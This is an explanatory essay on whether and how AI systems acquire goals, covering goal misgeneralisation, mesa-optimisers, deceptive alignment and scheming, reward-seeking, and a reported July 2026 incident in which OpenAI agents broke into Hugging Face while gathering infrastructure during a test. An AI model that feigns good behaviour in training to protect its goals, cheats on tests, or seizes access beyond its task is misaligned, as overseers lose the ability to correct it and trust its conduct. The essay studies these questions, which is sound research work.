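Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the convergence claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because one often cannot tell which of two options, such as a fortune or a large army, gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would include both the fortune and the army. His conclusion fits Bostrom's view that an agent has the strongest reason to improve itself if it could become the first superintelligence.

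The harshest criticism comes from the blogger Arepo, who also wrote the essay on "2.5 orthogonality theses". *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have amounted to a real prediction. Arepo suspects that nobody can repair the definition, and thinks that on the most charitable reading it is a poor predictor of how AI systems behave. Arepo, who disclaims any expertise in the field, adds that sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence have seldom come true.

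"Incoherent" is too strong. Turner's theorem and Thorstad's three claims are clear enough to argue about, and the claim that intelligence helps with many goals is coherent and true. *Instrumental convergence*, which defends the idea, gives an example of what it can explain. Explorers who found a huge machine full of superconducting cables could infer, before knowing its purpose, that advanced aliens had built it, because many different purposes would call for something like it. Arepo's complaint is fairer as a description of how people argue. They can easily defend the claim that power is useful and then rely on the claim that machines will seize it, which needs much more evidence.

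In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the attack, said in September that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often on the grounds that it might be useful to the group. To her, they seemed to want more knowledge, capability and freedom of action without a specific idea of how these would help them cheat on the test. Arepo criticises explanations of the attack that appeal to instrumental convergence. The agents' stated reasoning does fit that thesis, because they described infrastructure as useful for whatever they might need to do next. But they had also learned from a great deal of human writing in which people gather resources before they know what they will need them for, so they could have been imitating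 that behaviour.

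## When does a system have a goal, and when is that goal hidden?

OpenAI's agents may have wanted better infrastructure, or they may only have imitated people who do. Which is true depends partly on what it takes to have a goal. Interpretationists say a system has whatever goals best explain and predict its behaviour. Representationists say a system has a goal only if one of its internal states represents that goal and guides its behaviour. The two accounts usually lead to the same conclusions about people, but they can lead to different ones about machines.

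### Goals as explanations of behaviour

The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer can apply the laws of physics to its parts. She can assume it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Or she can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour she can reliably predict this way, over a wide range of cases, really has beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that this view requires no particular inner structure and no consciousness.

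The method can be applied to anything, so Dennett counts only the cases where it helps us predict what a system will do. He excludes a lectern, for example. One could say that it stays where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but we already knew that it would stay put and chose the desire to fit. The method does help with a chess computer. In most positions the computer has many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen make sense for a player who wants to win, so an opponent who knows nothing about its code can ignore the rest.

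Dennett thinks that people who attribute a goal to someone are describing a pattern that exists whether or not anybody notices it. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for shares. They would still miss the pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order. People describe this pattern by saying that the stockbroker wants the shares.

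For Dennett, a thermostat is the simplest case of a system with goals. It turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. But he admits that these beliefs and desires are minimal. If an engineer connected the same device to a different sensor and switch, it would control the water level in a tank, so nothing in it is about heat in particular. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, in which a system has a goal only if the goal unites actions that no single mechanism explains. A hungry animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical mechanism covers just those actions, but they can all be explained by saying that the animal wants food. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism, such as a metal strip that bends as it cools, explains every action, so by this test it has no goal.

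### Goals as inner states

Representationalists require an internal state that carries information, has a definite content and helps to cause behaviour, as Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. To be a desire, the state must also dispose the system to act in ways that would bring about that content if the system's beliefs were true. The route planner's stored destination nearly meets these conditions. A thermostat's dial setting represents a temperature and affects when the boiler starts, but the thermostat has hardly any beliefs for the setting to combine with, so a representationalist can reasonably deny that it wants anything.

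A chess program typically contains a rule that gives checkmate the highest score, so on both accounts it has the goal of winning. The accounts differ on its less obvious aims. A designer of chess programs once said that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The description helped predict the program's moves, but no such aim was written in the code. An interpretationist can take the remark literally, while a representationalist has to treat it as a convenient summary of what the program's other rules produce.

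Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply both accounts to language models. Coding agents, which are language models with tools such as code editors, divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. A desire to satisfy the user's request would naturally explain this behaviour. But a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to find one goal behind all its behaviour. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem and has no interest in chess. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the outputs, in which case the model may sometimes say things it does not believe.

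Some evidence suggests that the intentional stance works better on more capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred models' beliefs, used them to predict outputs, and found that the predictions were generally better for more capable models. This supports an interpretationist who attributes beliefs to language models. It is weaker evidence about the models' final goals, because a model that wants to help a user and a model that only wants the user's approval could have the same beliefs about the world.

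Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have an easier time with language models, since researchers can inspect everything that happens inside them. Friedman and Duede are less hopeful. Researchers often use a probe, a small program that learns to detect some feature from a model's internal activity. For a model that had learned the board game Othello, probes gave very different results when researchers labelled the squares "black" and "white" than when they used "mine" and "yours". A probe's results therefore depend on which concepts the researcher thought to look for.

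Friedman and Duede also doubt that a probe can tell a belief from an assumption that a system adopts for some purpose, as a barrister in court assumes her client is innocent. To tell them apart, one has to change the evidence and the stakes and see what the system does. The same difficulty applies to goals. A state that represents pleasing the user might encode the model's goal or only a prediction of what the user would like. An observer would have to see whether the model still acts on it when something else is at stake. This brings the two accounts closer together, and Dennett himself holds that an inner state counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour.

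### One choice and three explanations

Behaviour is therefore important evidence on either account, but it does not determine the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model an agent's actions, which are all an observer sees, as the output of a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much each option is worth to the agent, not the reward a training process assigns, and the planner turns those values into actions.

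Suppose that a man can have an apple or a slice of cake, and takes the apple. Three explanations fit equally well:

| Planner | Value of apple | Value of cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever is worth most | 1 | 0 | Apple |
| Takes whatever is worth least | −1 | 0 | Apple |
| Takes the apple whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Apple |

Suppose a man chooses an apple. He may like apples, he may dislike them and always choose badly, or he may follow a fixed rule and want nothing. Watching him make more choices does not show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to cover them. If he next takes tea rather than coffee, the first explanation gives tea a value of 1, the second gives it −1, and the third gives it 0 and adds another fixed rule. Even an observer who knew what he would do in every possible situation could not rule out any of the three.

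Because of this ambiguity, an assistant trying to help the man might rely on the wrong explanation and keep bringing him apples he hates. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the man's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

An observer cannot rely on the simplest explanation being the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Legg and Hutter do, by the length of the shortest program that describes something. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner, so the two are almost equally simple. The third is about as simple as an explanation can be, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, and this one contains little else.

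A realistic account of a human being would probably be longer, because it would have to say which of his choices are mistakes and how serious they are. It would have to include details like those from one experiment, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The first explanation, extended to the man's whole life, would give a value of 1 to whatever he did, so none of his actions would count as a mistake. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour explanations that nobody finds believable.

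Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that realistic accounts are more complex, and they call this claim a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language, much as Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the reference computer. The point about minus signs is more secure, because simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite in any reasonable language.

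Assumptions about how people choose, or about what they are likely to want, do help. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each option's value. If the apple is worth 1 and the cake 0, the man will take the apple about 73% of the time. Under this assumption, if he usually takes the apple, that is evidence that he likes apples.

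This assumption can mislead an observer when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a man buys cake whenever he passes a bakery, but often takes a longer way home to avoid it. Random mistakes would not easily explain both habits. An observer can conclude that he would rather not eat the cake if she assumes that people give too much weight to immediate pleasures, but she did not learn this just from watching him. Because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

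Interpretationism makes an assumption of this kind because it treats the system as rational. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality, then assumes less as circumstances require. This rules out the man who always picks what he likes least. But once an observer allows for mistakes, several interpretations may fit about equally well. Dennett accepts this, and he thinks that when people deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they want.

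The facts inside the man's head, which a representationalist would expect to settle the matter, can help but still need interpretation. For example, a program that stores 1 for the apple and searches for the highest number pursues apples, and so does a program that stores −1 and searches for the lowest. Someone who read the stored numbers without knowing how the program used them would get its goal backwards.

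### Unintended motives and hidden motives

An unintended motive is a goal that a system's makers did not mean it to have, and a hidden motive is a goal that neither its statements nor its ordinary behaviour reveals. People who worry about AI often have both in mind, but a system can have either without the other. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the makers of an AI agent wanted it to finish the course, but it exploited a bug and got a high score by crashing round in circles. Its motive was unintended but not hidden, since anyone watching could see that it was not trying to finish the race.

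A system's motive can be hidden from its users even when its developers intended it. Suppose a company builds a shopping assistant to favour products that earn the company a commission, and to tell customers that it recommends whatever suits them best. As long as the recommended products are reasonably good, customers have no way to detect the motive. The company's engineers know about it, though, so whether a motive is hidden depends on who is looking.

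The most worrying systems have a motive that even their makers cannot see. A coding assistant might aim only to pass its makers' tests, although they meant it to write code that works. If the tests are thorough, both aims lead to the same code, and the difference appears only when a test has a gap. By contrast, a chess program that was built to win and plainly tries to win has a motive that is both intended and visible.

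Interpretationists can accept hidden motives, because they can consider what a system would do in unusual situations as well as what it usually does. The coding assistant would behave differently if it found a faulty test, so its aim is hidden only from people who have never seen it in that situation. But if two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, an interpretationist has no reason to treat only one of them as real. A representationalist can still do so if the system has an inner state for only one of them.

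### Motives that a system cannot report

A motive can also stay hidden because the system itself does not know about it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what causes their own choices. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but explained their choices by qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

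Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard an experiment described tended to give the same explanations as the participants. They concluded that the participants had relied on common ideas about why people do things, rather than observing the causes of their own behaviour. Such explanations can be correct, but only when the common ideas happen to fit the case.

The stocking experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but not that they have motives they are unaware of, since presumably nobody wanted a pair because it was on the right. An experiment that Melvin Snyder and colleagues published in 1979 comes closer to showing such motives. People chose between two places to watch a film, one of them next to a disabled person. Most avoided the disabled person when the two places showed different films, but far fewer did when both showed the same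 film and they could not cite their taste in films as the reason. Comparing the two situations reveals a motive that no single choice would have revealed, but not whether people knew about the motive and concealed it or were unaware of it.

Even an honest report of a desire can be more definite than the desire itself. Dennett imagines a customer who orders some baked beans and is asked how many. He may give a number, though he had none in mind when he ordered. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that merely reordering questions can change what people say about their values.

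A language model has learned from many human explanations of human behaviour. When a user asks about its motives, it could therefore give a plausible account without detecting what caused its output, much as people who had only heard about Nisbett and Wilson's experiments gave plausible accounts of the participants' behaviour. If so, a false account would not be a lie, and making the model more honest would not make its accounts more accurate.

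### Do parents secretly want their genes to survive?

If neither behaviour nor testimony can be trusted to reveal a system's goal, the process that produced the system is not a reliable substitute, because it can explain why the system has a goal without showing what that goal is. Natural selection, for example, probably favoured parental love because it helped genes survive. This doesn't mean, as people sometimes say, that parents who think they love their children really want to spread their genes. Animals run the mechanisms they inherit without aiming at whatever made those mechanisms spread.

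The difference between loving a child and spreading genes shows when they require different choices. Suppose a clinic offers to create four children from a mother's eggs and find them good homes if she lets her sick son die. Each child would carry half of her genes, as her son does, so accepting would leave more copies of her genes. A loving mother would refuse, and a clearer explanation of the genetics would not change her mind. Adoptive parents make sacrifices for children who carry none of their genes. Similarly, a reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has grown much larger than the warbler.

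Parents on average invest less in stepchildren, but this doesn't show that they are after gene survival at some level. Parental love may depend on cues that usually go together with being a child's parent, such as having cared for the child from birth. Parents who responded only to these cues would show the same average difference without wanting anything for their genes. In Dennett's account, too, asking why somebody wants something normally stops at basic desires such as comfort and having children, with no ulterior motive behind them.

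In general, the fact that a process selected a system because it produced X does not show that the system secretly wants X, since the system could want something else that usually led to X. Calling the desire for X unconscious does not solve the problem. If such a desire never affected the mother's choices, even when love and gene survival called for different ones, it would explain nothing she does.

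More evidence could support the inference that a system has X as a goal. The system would have to be able to represent X. A reed warbler cannot represent genes, and no human parent could before biologists discovered them. A language model can read about how developers train such models, so it could represent what its training rewarded, though training might not make that its goal. The system should also pursue X when X is separated from the things that used to accompany it, and change its plans when it learns more about how to get X. If researchers could find the inner state that represents X, changing that state should change what the system does. To show that the goal is also hidden, they would need evidence that the system conceals it, for example by acting on it only when it believes nobody is watching.

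A few people may meet most of these conditions. DNA tests have revealed that some fertility doctors secretly used their own sperm to treat patients, and several fathered dozens of children. They understood heredity, used a method that none of their ancestors had, and hid it, often without any wish to bring up the children. Their behavior fits a desire to spread their genes far better than ordinary parental love does. It could also be laziness, since a doctor could always use his own sperm when a donor failed to turn up. Laziness would be a weaker explanation if he did so even with a suitable donor sample in the freezer.

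## Which goals does training give an AI system?

Developers choose the number that training raises or lowers, but the system may end up with a different goal, or with none. Natural selection favoured gene survival and produced parents who love their children. Training could similarly produce a system whose goal is something that accompanied reward during training. The goal it acquires depends on what the training process changes and which situations arise during training.

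### Predicting the next word

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. As Hanada explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs fit the data badly, and then adjust the parameters to bring it down. For a language model the data are texts, and the loss for each word (or piece of a word) is:

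loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, the loss for that word is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. The training program lowers the loss by a method called gradient descent. It calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with more text.

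Hanada explains the reasoning behind such losses with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20. The probability of this result is about 0.001 for a fair coin and peaks at about 0.24 for a coin with an 85% chance of heads. The loss is also lowest at 85%, where it averages 0.42 per toss, compared with 0.69 for a model that assumes a fair coin. Training on these tosses would teach a model to predict heads without giving it the goal of producing heads. Similarly, the loss for predicting text doesn't specify any outcome that the model should bring about in the world, and a model can learn to predict both ransom notes and police reports without siding with the criminals or the police.

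Prediction nevertheless produces abilities that no developer made a target. Some texts contain "17 + 25 =" followed by "42", so a network that can add will have a lower loss than one that cannot. People often call such abilities by-products of prediction because they weren't intended, but they aren't by-products in the biologists' sense, since training favours the ability to add for its own effect on the loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggests a possibility closer to the biologists' sense, which is that a network that has to reason about people's plans in order to predict them might be able to use the same machinery to make plans of its own.

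### Strengthening whatever came before the reward

Developers usually go on to train a language model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from human ratings or automatic tests. Training makes outputs similar to the one the model produced more or less likely, depending on the reward. Suppose a model gives each of two replies a probability of 50%, picks one, and receives a reward of 1. In the simplest method, with a large step size, this raises the probability of that reply to 73%. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to 27%, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged.

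In this calculation, the reward only sets the direction and size of the change, and the model doesn't have to observe the reward. The change affects the parameters that contributed to the choice, so it strengthens whatever computation produced the reply. That computation could be an attempt to help the user, a habit of phrasing or a guess about what the grader likes. In slides about what reward might correspond to in people, de Font Reaulx distinguishes the demand that reward provide signals for updating from the demand that it be what an agent tries to achieve. Reinforcement learning guarantees only that reward meets the first demand.

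### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used the game to show how a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct.

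Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels of a video game. They rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earned as much as looking for the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities in the new situation but pursued a goal other than the one its reward specified.

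Someone who only counted coins could miss this, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level also collected coins elsewhere.

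"Run to the right" was only one of several guesses about the agent's goal. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall, since the coin always lay beside it. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But their training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The same training had therefore produced two different proxies in one system.

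In another of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent treated the keys as an end rather than a means. It went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys at the top of the screen.

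Calling any of this a goal requires some justification, because the same behaviour can be explained in many ways. A reflex of pressing "right" while dodging obstacles, for example, would explain much of what the coin agent did. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed if it is more probable assuming the system is pursuing some goal than assuming it is following fixed responses. In a simple grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. But they constructed these paths to illustrate the definition, and the test requires too much computation for complex environments.

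### Search inside the model

Hubinger and colleagues consider systems that more clearly have goals. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible parameters for a network. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, the two may have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

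They expect training to favour search when a network has to deal with a wide variety of situations. A few rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, but no list of rules covers every position in chess. They illustrate this with a formula for how much optimisation goes into the network's behaviour in each situation:

total = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues compare networks that search for a response whenever they act with networks that don't, using what they describe as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The model measures optimisation in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose training can supply 100 bits, and building each bit of search ability uses up 10 of them. If there are five situations that need entirely different responses, a network that never searches gets 20 bits in each, while one whose training went entirely into search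 gets 10. With fifty such situations, the network without search gets only 2 bits in each, and the searching network still gets 10.

A preference for simple networks also makes search more likely, because a method for solving mazes takes less space to store than a list of every turn in one long maze. More memory and a larger network make search easier to learn. A network is less likely to learn search if its computing time is limited or if the designers have already built in a search procedure.

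Training evaluates a network's outputs, not the objective it uses to choose them. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that training rewards light. A system whose objective is to press buttons and one whose objective is to produce light will both press the button as often as they can. The delay before the reward is a clue that it comes from the light, but training cannot use this clue to favour either system, because they behave identically. They may behave differently in situations that did not occur in training.

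Pursuing a proxy can even be an advantage, because it saves the system from working out what leads to reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, it would have to work out that an injury would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that a child who dislikes pain doesn't need to make.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that knowing a network's internal objective would help much in predicting its behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans and chooses the one that another program rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the planner would find one that fooled the rating program, such as endlessly cleaning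 the operating theatre and never operating. They don't expect it to choose blackmail, because mentions of blackmail didn't distinguish safe plans from risky ones in the rating program's training data. The example works because the rating program only recognises features of plans. If a network rated plans by predicting their consequences, its objective would be a much better guide to its behaviour.

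### When good behaviour is a strategy

The coin agent did well in training because running to the right happened to lead to the coin. A more capable system might do well deliberately, because it understood that poor results would lead training to change its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training will make A its goal, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it will keep its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

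The strategy makes sense only if the agent cares about what happens after the current round, knows roughly what training rewards, and expects that training will eventually stop or no longer be able to change the agent. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would produce goals that extend beyond the current round, although a task that required planning across rounds might produce them. Knowledge of training is easier to acquire. For example, a system that forecasts technology shares might read news about how companies train AI.

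Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. He points out that the usual account of scheming also requires good behaviour to protect the system's goal effectively, since pretending would not help if training kept changing the goal anyway. The system would also have to value the future power more than whatever it gave up by not pursuing its goal immediately.

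If a system started behaving this way, further training might do little to correct it. Its outputs would be the same whatever it ultimately wanted, so training would hardly favour one goal over another. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the goal would then "crystallise".

### Counting the possible goals

According to Carlsmith, much of the case for expecting schemers depends on a counting argument. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high rewards, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will earn high rewards in order to gain power later. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high rewards, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith himself prefers a looser version of the argument, in which the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there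 seem to be many ways to end up with one.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost all the possible functions that answer those 992 correctly get most of the others wrong. Such networks nevertheless learn to add, though counting functions would lead us to expect them to fail on new problems.

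Networks can fail to generalize. Other researchers deliberately produced some that were nearly perfect on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The parameters of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training does not end up at them. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the possible outcomes of a certain kind gives no evidence of how likely training is to produce that kind.

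Critics think counting arguments depend on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online post, uses a nineteenth-century puzzle to explain the problem with this principle. Someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if she picks the two end points at random, 1/2 if she picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if she picks the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. The question has no answer until she says how she chose the line. Similarly, we cannot say how likely an AI system is to end up with a particular goal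 without knowing something about how training produces goals.

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader defends a version of the argument that gives more weight to simpler possibilities. This version correctly predicts that networks learn to add, because addition is simpler than nearly all the other functions that fit the examples. But it still leaves far more unwanted goals than wanted ones. The reader adds that almost any goal fits the training data if the system is a capable schemer, since it will give the right answers whatever its goal is.

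This reply exposes a weakness in the comparison with arithmetic. A network's success on new problems shows that it has learned to add, but a schemer would also solve them, so the success doesn't show why the network adds correctly. However, the reply assumes a system that can already scheme. Its author accepts that the coin agents were far from able to scheme, that the best language models may not be well described as schemers, and that scheming takes more computation than honesty.

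Another participant uses the coin experiment to defend Belrose and Pope. Countless strange rules would fit a training set in which a few coins have moved, yet the agent learned to look for coins. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position, arguing that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers actually train AI. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would not give it legs, but evolution produced legs many times because they are useful.

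That seems right, and it also counts against Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming is not enough to justify such a low figure. They briefly offer evidence that training works against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. But people also respond to subtle signs, and language models learn from what people write, so this tendency can't rule scheming out.

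### Reward, dispositions or a character

One hypothesis is that a trained system comes to pursue reward itself, or the approval of whatever grades it. One argument for this is that such a system would do well on every training task, including those with faulty tests, where a system that wanted only to do the tasks properly would sometimes lose marks.

Turner, who proved the theorem about power, takes the opposing view that reward is not the optimisation target. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these usually concern the task rather than the reward. Training also favours anything that always accompanied the reward, such as running to the right in the coin game. He expects a system to acquire many dispositions, each active in situations like those that strengthened it. Belrose and Pope similarly think that training produces habits that depend on context,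 and that a goal is at most a convenient description of those habits.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between those algorithms. A program that predicts how much reward each plan will bring and picks the plan with the most is pursuing reward, but one that only becomes more likely to repeat rewarded actions need not represent reward at all. Language models are a harder case because the text they are trained on before reinforcement learning includes discussion of graders and rewards. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reasoning about how to satisfy the grader, which the coin agent was incapable of.

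Persona accounts, which attracted attention in 2025 and 2026, start from the first stage of training. To predict text, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds speak and act. Later training makes it respond as one of them, usually a helpful assistant. Its apparent goals are the character's, just as an actor playing Macbeth speaks as someone who wants the crown. Belrose and Pope's essay contains a related idea, that a system imitating data in which people pursue a goal will behave as if it has a similar goal.

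Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for departing too far from the original model. The reward then works like evidence that changes how probable each behaviour is. Suppose a model writes an honest solution 90% of the time and a cheating one 10% of the time, and only cheating earns a reward of 1. With a moderate penalty, the model that best balances reward against penalty cheats about 23% of the time. If the persona account is right, this training could also make the model more likely to adopt the character of someone who cheats at other things.

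The three hypotheses agree about how a system behaves while graders are watching and their tests are sound. They make different predictions about other situations:

| Situation | Pursues reward | Has context-bound dispositions | Plays a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating would pass the test and nobody would notice | Cheats | Cheats if similar shortcuts earned rewards before | Cheats if the character would |
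| The system believes that nobody is keeping score | Has no reason to do the task well | Carries on as it did in training | Carries on as the character would |
| The task is unlike anything in training | Tries to work out what a grader would reward | Varies, depending on which familiar tasks this one resembles | Shows the character's usual traits |
| Training rewarded one narrow kind of misconduct | Misbehaves elsewhere only if it expects a reward | Misbehaves mainly in similar situations | May misbehave in unrelated ways |

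A single system could fit more than one column. For example, a model might play an assistant who badly wants approval, and it might also have habits of its own in a conversation that resembles a school exam.

### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Many people who expect training to produce unintended goals compare it to natural selection. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for relying on this analogy to support their claim that AI systems would have preferences very different from people's, without offering a testable theory. Hubinger and colleagues also use the analogy, but say it would not survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that unintended goals can arise.

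Natural selection produced minds that plan brilliantly for ends other than reproduction. This shows that an outer optimiser can produce a skilled planner whose goal differs from the one the optimiser selects for. But this is one case, and we cannot infer from it how often that would happen with a different optimiser.

The human case is a poor guide for several reasons. Natural selection could shape brains only indirectly, through genes, while gradient descent adjusts each parameter of a network. As Hubinger and colleagues note, early humans could have had genetic fitness as a goal only if they had been born with some idea of DNA, whereas a language model can read what its developers want. That should make it easier for the model to acquire the intended goal, but it also gives the model the knowledge it would need to pretend to have that goal.

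Developers can also notice a proxy and change the training, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a few levels. Nobody could correct our ancestors' liking for sweetness before soft drinks arrived. Belrose and Pope argue that evolution and training both have a fairly easy task, because they only need to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to meet. That holds only until the situations change, as they did when people invented contraception.

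### Are the known cases too mild to matter?

Thorstad accepts that goals sometimes misgeneralise, but argues that no known case is nearly severe enough to support predictions of catastrophe, and that many known cases involve very simple systems. Besides the agent that hoarded keys, he mentions one that learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where there were plenty, and then deforested new environments. He expects such failures to become less likely and less varied as systems become more capable and train in a broader range of environments, and he thinks a language model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to hoard keys.

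The coin experiment supports him in part, since moving a few coins was enough to correct the agent's goal. But it also shows that variety helps only if it separates the intended goal from the proxy. The original 100,000 levels varied in obstacles and layout, but this didn't teach the agent to pursue the coin, because the coin never moved. Developers who don't know which proxy a system has learned may not know what to vary.

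The known cases are also mild partly because the agents were playing games. An agent that can only move a character across a screen cannot do much harm, whatever its goal is. In July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were far from simple, and they damaged a real company's security. But we cannot tell from the break-in alone whether they were pursuing a higher score, following habits that training had strengthened, or behaving like the hackers they had read about.

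## What have tests found about unintended motives in AI systems?

A tester can tell whether a model is pursuing reward only when the behaviour that earns reward differs from the behaviour developers want. Ordinary tests seldom provide such cases, because graders mostly reward what developers want. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, created such cases by changing what models believed about their graders. Others have planted objectives in models to see whether auditors could find them, or asked whether models' choices are consistent enough to reflect any goal.

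### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The agent that ran past the coin would not count, because it earned rewards without representing a grader.

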